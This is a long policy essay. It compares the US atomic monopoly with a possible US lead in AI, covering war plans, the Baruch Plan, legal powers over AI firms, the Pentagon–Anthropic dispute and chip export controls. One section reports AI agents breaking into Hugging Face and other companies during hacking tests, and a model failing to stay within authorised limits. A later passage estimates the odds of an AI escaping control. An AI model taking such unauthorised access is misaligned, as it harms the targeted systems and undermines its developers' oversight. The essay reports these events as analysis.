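The official figures are more trustworthy because they come from the government's own records, but they still make the arsenal look readier than it was. When David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, inspected the Los Alamos laboratory in January 1947, he found only one bomb that would probably have worked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg writes in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each bomb, and that through 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers able to carry one.

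Those bombers needed bases close to the Soviet Union. The first American war plan, Pincher, relied on Britain, Egypt and India, as Gentile explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000). The planners also knew so little about the Soviet Union that they could discuss its industry only in general terms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*.

Meanwhile, the United States cut its armed forces from 12 million people in June 1945 to 3 million a year later and 1.6 million by mid-1947. The Soviet Union demobilised too, but American planners still expected its army to overrun much of Western Europe if war came.

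In May 1949 a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that it expected an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but that the bombing might make the population more willing to fight. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the Joint Chiefs approved a war plan that December in which they assumed they would lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back onto the continent as the Allies had done against Germany. Soviet planners seem to have pictured the war in much the same way.

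### Who controlled the bomb at home

The army had run the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the project's successor agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival one. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, put a commission of five civilians in charge. The armed forces got a liaison committee that could follow the commission's work on weapons. The commission kept physical custody of the bombs and would hand them over only on the president's order.

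The Act gave the federal government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Information about making atomic weapons became secret as soon as anyone produced it, even someone who had never worked for the government.

Even under civilian control, few civilians knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a 1949 speech in which McMahon complained that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or 500. Most members of Congress therefore voted on military budgets without knowing how strong the country was.

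The Act also shut out Britain, the United States' closest ally, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to share the work, and in 1944 to continue after the war, but they kept both agreements secret. McMahon later said he would have written a different law if he had known about them. Being shut out gave Britain a reason to build its own bomb. It decided to do so in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952.

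### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was debating the Act, the government was preparing to offer control of atomic energy to an international body. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led the work, advised by a panel that included Lilienthal and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report of March 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the mines, materials and plants in the world needed to make a bomb. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, the panel wanted the authority to do advanced research itself, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

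Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch made one major change, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The original plan had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, but Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss how to enforce the ban.

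The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Ten countries voted for the American plan in the UN commission on 31 December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

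A more generous American offer would probably have failed too. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. There may still have been slightly more room for a deal. In the IAEA Bulletin (1986), a former scientific adviser to the French delegation recalls a 1947 Soviet proposal that closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty.

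### How Stalin answered the monopoly

The United States never openly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb during these years, but it did hint at the possibility. At a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he might pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis of 1948 to signal that America might defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, although these particular aircraft could not carry them.

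Stalin responded by refusing to make concessions, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". According to Holloway, he feared that concessions would look weak and invite more pressure. The bomb made him more cautious about starting a war but less willing to compromise in negotiations. It also gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, most notably in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The monopoly may therefore have helped the United States protect its allies, but it did not enable the country to dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

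### The debate over preventive war

A country that expects to lose its advantage may be tempted to fight before that happens. A preventive war is an attack on a rival that might become dangerous later, whereas a pre-emptive war is meant to stop an attack that seems imminent.

Gentile, an army officer and historian, finds that preventive war had support at high levels of the American government. In 1947 the board that evaluated the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs marked those paragraphs for Truman's attention and told him that such a large change in policy was a political decision for the president. Advocating preventive war in public was riskier. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace",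 and the State Department disowned the speech. Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview and lost his post as head of the Air War College.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that such thinking was surprisingly common between 1945 and 1954. The asset was American nuclear superiority, which would lose much of its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. In his account, worries about this shift did much to shape American policy. American leaders were cautious early in the Korean War because they thought the country was militarily weak, and by 1953 they were more willing to risk a wider war because it had rearmed.

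*Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses Trachtenberg's later book on the subject. Richard Betts finds Trachtenberg a little too sympathetic to preventive war, but credits him with admitting that his research changed his mind about how common the motive was. Robert Jervis doubts that leaders follow such consistent strategies, since they often improvise under pressure.

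Truman wrote in his memoirs that it was foolish to think war could stop war. *NSC 68*, the government's strategy review of April 1950, also rejected preventive war, both on moral grounds and because an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. *Background For War*, a 1950 article in Time, warned that Soviet leaders could abandon their ruined cities and rule from the capitals of Western Europe. The United States would then have to bomb its friends, leave them under Soviet rule or invade Europe.

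### Could not, or would not?

The shortage of bombs is enough to explain American restraint until about 1948. With 13 bombs and few crews to deliver them, the United States could not have disarmed or occupied a country as large as the Soviet Union. The shortage explains less about later years, when the official stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949 to 1,169 in 1953. At the end of 1949, the Soviet Union had only enough plutonium for its third bomb. But the growing American arsenal could not stop the Soviet army from entering Western Europe, and Soviet bombs soon put European cities at risk.

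The shortage was also partly a choice. The government could have spent more on bombs and kept more soldiers in Europe, but voters wanted their relatives brought home and military spending cut. Public opinion therefore limited the government's options long before anyone proposed an attack.

Law seems to have mattered least. The Atomic Energy Act determined who had custody of the bombs, but the president could order their release. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but no president tested whether Congress would approve a preventive war.

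The effect of moral restraint is hard to measure, because no one offered Truman a plan that promised a quick victory with few losses. His objections to starting a war were probably sincere, but he also had strong military reasons not to start one. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester sets out the opposing moral case, that a war with a few primitive bombs might have prevented a later one in which both sides used hydrogen bombs. That later war never came, so a preventive war would have killed enormous numbers of people to avert something that did not happen, though Truman could not have known this.

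### What carries over to AI

A country can badly misjudge its lead over a rival. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, and the present American lead in AI is hard to measure too. The timing of Stalin's decree suggests that a lead can also provoke the rival it is supposed to restrain.

Congress put atomic energy under government ownership before there was a private industry to object, but private companies already own the best AI models and most of the chips. A government that wanted the same control over AI would have to take over some of the world's most valuable businesses or work through them.

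AI is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed plans for the bomb from Los Alamos to Moscow, and the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, calls his information a key factor in Soviet progress. Soviet engineers still spent years mining uranium and building reactors to make plutonium. A rival that stole a model's weights would avoid most of the comparable work in AI, although it would still need chips, the closest equivalent of plutonium.

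An atomic bomb earned no money, so the United States lost little by refusing to share it. AI companies have to sell their products, even though this helps rivals copy them. But the United States can use AI every day to become richer, whereas it could use a bomb only to attack or threaten. AI may also help design its own improvements, which a bomb could not do.

The United States would have much less time to use a lead in AI than it had with the atomic bomb. The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, seven times the average gap between American and Chinese models. Seven months after its first nuclear test, the United States had fewer than ten bombs. AI could come into use faster because a developer can copy software onto any suitable chip within hours, but new weapons would still take years to build. China also already has strong models, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb.

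Nick Bostrom thinks that the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 may be a poor guide to what a leader in AI would do. In *Superintelligence* he suggests that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, and could in theory have used it to create a single world authority. It did not try, but he argues that the usual reasons for human restraint, such as doubt, aversion to risk and difficulty coordinating, might not hold back a superintelligent machine. This argument fits a machine that acts for itself better than one controlled by a president, who would have the same doubts as Truman. The war plans also suggest that Bostrom overestimates the advantage America had.

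The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the nuclear age as a whole. It concludes that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed nuclear dominance was achievable or safe. That is strong evidence about nuclear weapons, but an advocate of AI dominance can reply that superintelligence might give a president much better reasons for confidence.

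Aschenbrenner compares the step from AGI to superintelligence to the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which he thinks mattered at least as much as the first bomb. One American device tested in 1954 was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But the hydrogen bomb did not give the United States control either. The United States tested its first full design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type nine months later and a full one in November 1955. By then the leaders of both countries had begun to treat nuclear war as unacceptable, even though the United States still had far more weapons.

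## Who in the United States would control the lead?

Private companies own nearly all of America's AI, whereas after 1946 the federal government owned the country's atomic bombs, the plants that made their fuel and the secrets of how to build them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 71 per cent counts chips by owner, and it is close to the American share by location (72 per cent) only by coincidence.

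The companies with the most chips do not always have the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
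| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The US government would not automatically control an American lead in AI. If Anthropic had the world's best model, it would own the weights, and a cloud company would own the chips that run them. To use the model against a rival, a president would need both companies to cooperate, or a legal way to compel them.

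The Chinese party-state controls its companies more tightly than the US government does. Two former White House officials point out in *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) that the Pentagon regards Tencent and other large AI companies as central to China's programme for sharing technology between industry and the military. In return, the state has given its companies security help and, in the past, secrets stolen from American businesses. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party has committees inside large private companies, and state bodies hold small "golden shares" in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba that give them a say in management. In 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start.

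This control has cost Chinese technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value since the crackdown that followed the Ant decision. But in a crisis Beijing could probably direct its laboratories within days, while Washington might have to argue with American laboratories in court.

### What can Washington make the companies do?

As a customer, the government can write its own terms into contracts and turn down suppliers that reject them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) also lets agencies exclude a company's products from the work of their contractors and subcontractors, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Exclusion can cost a company a lot of business, but it can't make the company supply anything.

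A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending chips, software or technical knowledge abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration withdrew that rule four months later. Judges rarely interfere, because the law exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review. Free speech protections may still limit these controls. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court found that requiring licences to publish encryption code violated the First Amendment. It later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules.

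The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president compel a company to accept a government order and put it ahead of other customers' orders. The government could use it to claim time on a cloud company's chips. Judges have read the Act broadly. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an appeals court accepted that informal requests from officials to put military work first could excuse an aircraft maker's late delivery of airliners. It is less clear whether the government could use the Act to get a model without restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that an unrestricted version of its model is a different product.

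The president's emergency powers mostly concern dealings with foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring an emergency, block transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest. Judges stopped Trump from using it to ban TikTok in 2020, and the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it did not authorise his tariffs. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it is uncertain whether data centres would count as such facilities.

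Classification normally covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it, so it doesn't cover a laboratory's own discoveries. A 1951 law lets officials impose secrecy on a patent application, but a laboratory can avoid that by not applying. The 1946 Act covered atomic secrets no matter who discovered them. In 1979 a judge used the atomic energy law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. The government would probably need a new law from Congress to treat a private training method the same way as atomic secrets.

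The leading case on outright seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any Act of Congress gave Truman this power. Justice Robert Jackson added a test that later courts have relied on. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman's power was weak because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

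A president who seized OpenAI by decree would probably lose in court for the same reason, unless a statute authorised the seizure. A 1948 law might, because it still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for certain military goods. Congress could also nationalise a laboratory, but the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay fair compensation. Published estimates of Anthropic's value when it joined the stock market in November 2026 run from about $1.3 trillion to almost $2 trillion. It would be cheaper for the federal government to buy a stake by agreement, as it did in August 2025 when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

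*Youngstown* may also protect an AI company less well than it protected the steel companies. The government held the mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. A court can order officials to return a steel mill, but if they had copied an AI model's weights before the ruling, nobody could be sure that they had deleted every copy.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most important test of these powers so far began with a contract under which Anthropic supplied Claude for classified military systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article, relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. But Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

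Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a court opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

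Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations under each in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under the first law, a section of the military code (10 U.S.C. § 3252), was invalid. She also found that it violated the First Amendment because the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second law, FASCSA, by two votes to one.

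The two rulings are compatible. Steptoe explains that the appeals judges did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none, but held that FASCSA requires only a risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms. The government feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate while soldiers' lives depended on it.

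Some of this evidence was thin. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that FASCSA does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

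Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). By early December there was no report of a decision. For now the Pentagon can remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still use it.

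So far neither side has got what it wanted. The Pentagon can exclude Claude but hasn't obtained it on its own terms. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted in November that the department does not use the model for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the court's opinion describes. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

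Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Yet it went public on 19 November, during its dispute with the Pentagon, after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. Ant Group's fate suggests that a Chinese company could not have done this. The Pentagon could withstand the dispute partly because it can buy from Anthropic's competitors. If one company had a long lead over the others, its refusal would hurt the Pentagon far more, and the government would face more pressure to seize its model.

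### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government has otherwise relied on promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House Accord. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also said they would try to keep their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk only its reputation and the president's anger.

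Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. In government usage, "Super Intelligence" therefore also covers today's models.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The force is a committee, although Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed services. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders include Michael and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

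The committee has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the proper role of government, so its report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. Its charter includes finding ways to improve the federal response to breaches and hacks "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It therefore gains no new powers over the companies. Clayton must also keep America ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). With both tasks, he will find it hard to recommend anything that slows American developers.

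The government and the companies still cooperate when their interests coincide. In statements around the start of December, federal agencies and eight companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Anthropic was one of the eight, although the Pentagon still considered it a risk. Amodei had also just published an essay on what AI legislation should contain.

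### Who may use the strongest models?

AI developers largely decide for themselves who can use their models' most advanced abilities. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

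Such a decision affects national security because the first organisations to get the model can find and repair flaws in their software before anyone else. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested American models with their safeguards switched off, a level of access that most American companies lack. Officials in Washington try to influence these choices. In May Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was dealing with it, though his department had blacklisted the company two months earlier.

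Restrictions of this kind work only while the lead lasts. If Chinese open-weight models reach the same hacking ability four to seven months later, neither OpenAI nor the White House will have a say in who uses it.

### One national project or several?

The government could avoid bargaining with many companies by merging them into one project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that such a merger would do more harm than good, but stress that nobody should be confident either way.

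Together, the five developers in the table used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, merging them and pooling their chips would put the joint project ln(3.5) / ln(15) = 0.46 years, or between five and six months, ahead of where OpenAI would have been. The project would get this boost only once, and if bureaucracy and weaker competition made it improve a quarter more slowly than OpenAI would have, it would lose that lead in about 22 months. China might also respond by merging its own projects, or by trying to slow the American one with a blockade of Taiwan.

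Hadshar and Davidson note that a bigger lead could make AI development safer, because the United States would have time to pause just before superintelligence. But politicians who had created the project to beat China might refuse to pause.

Security is the best argument for a merger. One project has fewer networks to defend and could use the government's protection. But it would also attract more determined spies, and a very large project might have as many people and buildings to protect as several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to work better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. They also see no reason the government could not protect several companies, or require them to meet its security standards.

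Having fewer projects might also reduce the chance of a disaster. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of building an AI system that escaped control, five projects would have a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one escape. This calculation exaggerates the benefit of merging, because laboratories use similar methods, so their failures would not be independent, and a single project would still build one risky model after another. Merging would also remove the incentive competitors have to look for faults in each other's models.

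Hadshar and Davidson object mainly that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the merged project would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also be closer to the president, and an insider could more easily seize control of it. Congress could write checks into its charter, but a later government could remove those checks more easily than it could remove a competitor.

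A compromise would limit the national project to the first, most expensive stage of training. Private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. Alternatively, the leading company could stay private but be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, rivals would never be more than about ten months behind.

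Hadshar and Davidson argue that rising training costs favour a small number of projects, but not necessarily just one. They are replying to the view that these costs make a merger inevitable. If AGI would earn R in total and each project costs C, up to R / C companies can cover their costs by splitting the revenue equally. Two projects can therefore cover their costs if total revenue is at least twice the cost of one.

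Buchanan and Collins want the companies to stay separate and work more closely with the state. Under their "grand bargain", Washington would help with electricity, visas for foreign researchers and protection against spies. The companies would help officials understand AI and bring it into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. They cite the Second World War, when Ford built bombers for the government and DuPont worked on the Manhattan Project. They also warn that Britain and France invented the tank but suffered when Germany mastered it first. Buchanan advises Anthropic, among other companies, so he has an interest in the companies getting this help.

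The bargain would preserve several centres of power, but only if both sides honour it. Buchanan and Collins report that many of the government's AI experts have lost their jobs or left, which makes it harder for officials to judge what the companies tell them. They also consider strict limits on surveillance and other abuses essential for winning developers' trust. Within months of their essay, the Pentagon and Anthropic had clashed over such limits.

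### When developers lose control of their systems

Contracts and court rulings can determine who instructs an AI system, but the system may not follow those instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic has also reported that its agents hacked other companies.

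METR concluded that the agents' attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test would score them, so it is not good evidence that AI seeks power. But it shows that a leading developer can go days without noticing what its own systems are doing. Testing sometimes catches such problems earlier. In September Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

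Nationalisation would not solve this problem, because a government that took over OpenAI would take over the same agents. It could also make the consequences worse. If agents from a government project broke into a Chinese military network, China would have little reason to believe that the US government had not ordered the attack.

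## Could the American political system hold a steady course?

Even if the federal government gained firm control over the AI companies, its leaders would keep changing. Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and a third of the Senate every two years, and a president every four. Congress and the courts can block the president, the 50 states pass their own laws, and companies lobby both federal and state governments. Sceptics conclude that such a government could not use an AI lead to pursue one goal for long.

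### Two-year terms and nine-month doublings

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If that continues, quarterly sales grow over m months by a factor of

2^(m/9)

| Term of office | Months | Growth in quarterly sales of compute |
|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives | 24 | about 6 times |
| President | 48 | about 40 times |
| Senate | 72 | 256 times |

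An AI law can go out of date before the legislators who passed it face re-election. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs will be 16 times bigger after one two-year House term. A threshold that only a few companies cross today would then cover many more, including some far behind the frontier.

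The mismatch will shrink if spending on chips grows more slowly, as it probably must. But even if sales doubled only every 18 months, they would grow more than sixfold in a presidential term.

### Why statutes last and executive orders don't

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on the idea in *Veto Players* (2002). Three veto players must agree to an ordinary federal statute: the House, the Senate and the president. The Senate's rules usually require 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so the minority party there is often a fourth. Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

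Suppose AI rules run from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (very strict), and that the House prefers 8, the Senate 6 and the president 3. A law at 5 can't move in either direction, because the president blocks anything stricter and the House blocks anything looser. If an election shifts the House's preference to 4, the law stays at 5 because the Senate still blocks anything looser. Statutes therefore tend to survive elections, and the further apart the House, Senate and president are, the harder it is to change the law.

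But if Congress has left the decision to the president, he can move the rule from 5 to 3 on his first day, and Congress can't move it back, because he would veto the bill. A successor who prefers 7 can move it there just as quickly.

American chip controls work in this second way. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch decide which exports need a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, can also change them without first publishing a draft or asking for comments, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

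By the same theory, a government with one veto player can change course fastest. China's government began cracking down on its technology companies in 2020, but in February 2025 Xi Jinping met their founders to encourage them. China has an advantage in continuity mostly because Xi has no fixed date for leaving office.

### Chip export policy from 2022 to 2026

The Biden administration began the current controls in October 2022, restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said a month earlier that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, one of the administration's goals was to weaken Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips. Nvidia designed slower chips for China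 that stayed just within the limits, and officials tightened the rules a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They tightened the rules again in December 2024 by adding further controls.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing to most of the world and sorted countries into tiers. The administration wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted security conditions access to the best models and large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Nvidia campaigned against the rule. In May, days before companies had to comply with most of its requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce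 the rule. Officials said the rule would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the government formally rescinded it only in November 2026, 18 months after that announcement.

The Trump administration had meanwhile tightened controls on China. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump personally, and in July the administration agreed to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying the United States should sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue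 from these sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

Another rule was in force for only about six weeks. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies, because those companies had been using subsidiaries to get around the controls. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year as part of the trade truce with China.

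In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. A January 2026 rule put the decision into effect, and officials began to judge each licence application separately instead of presuming they would refuse it. A company may send China no more than half as many of these chips as it ships to American customers, and it must show that the exports won't delay American orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change on national security grounds, calling it necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI.

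The government also takes 25 per cent, which it collects as an import tariff because the 2018 Act forbids any fee in connection with an export licence and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips come from Taiwan, so the administration requires them to pass through the United States for testing and charges the tariff when they arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the tariff's legality debatable.

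The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, then pressed his staff to speed up approvals. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues. Those chips would provide about three-quarters as much computing power as China had from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. None had been shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

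The latest change followed a scandal at Nvidia. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. Huang says he never thought she was a spy. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors.

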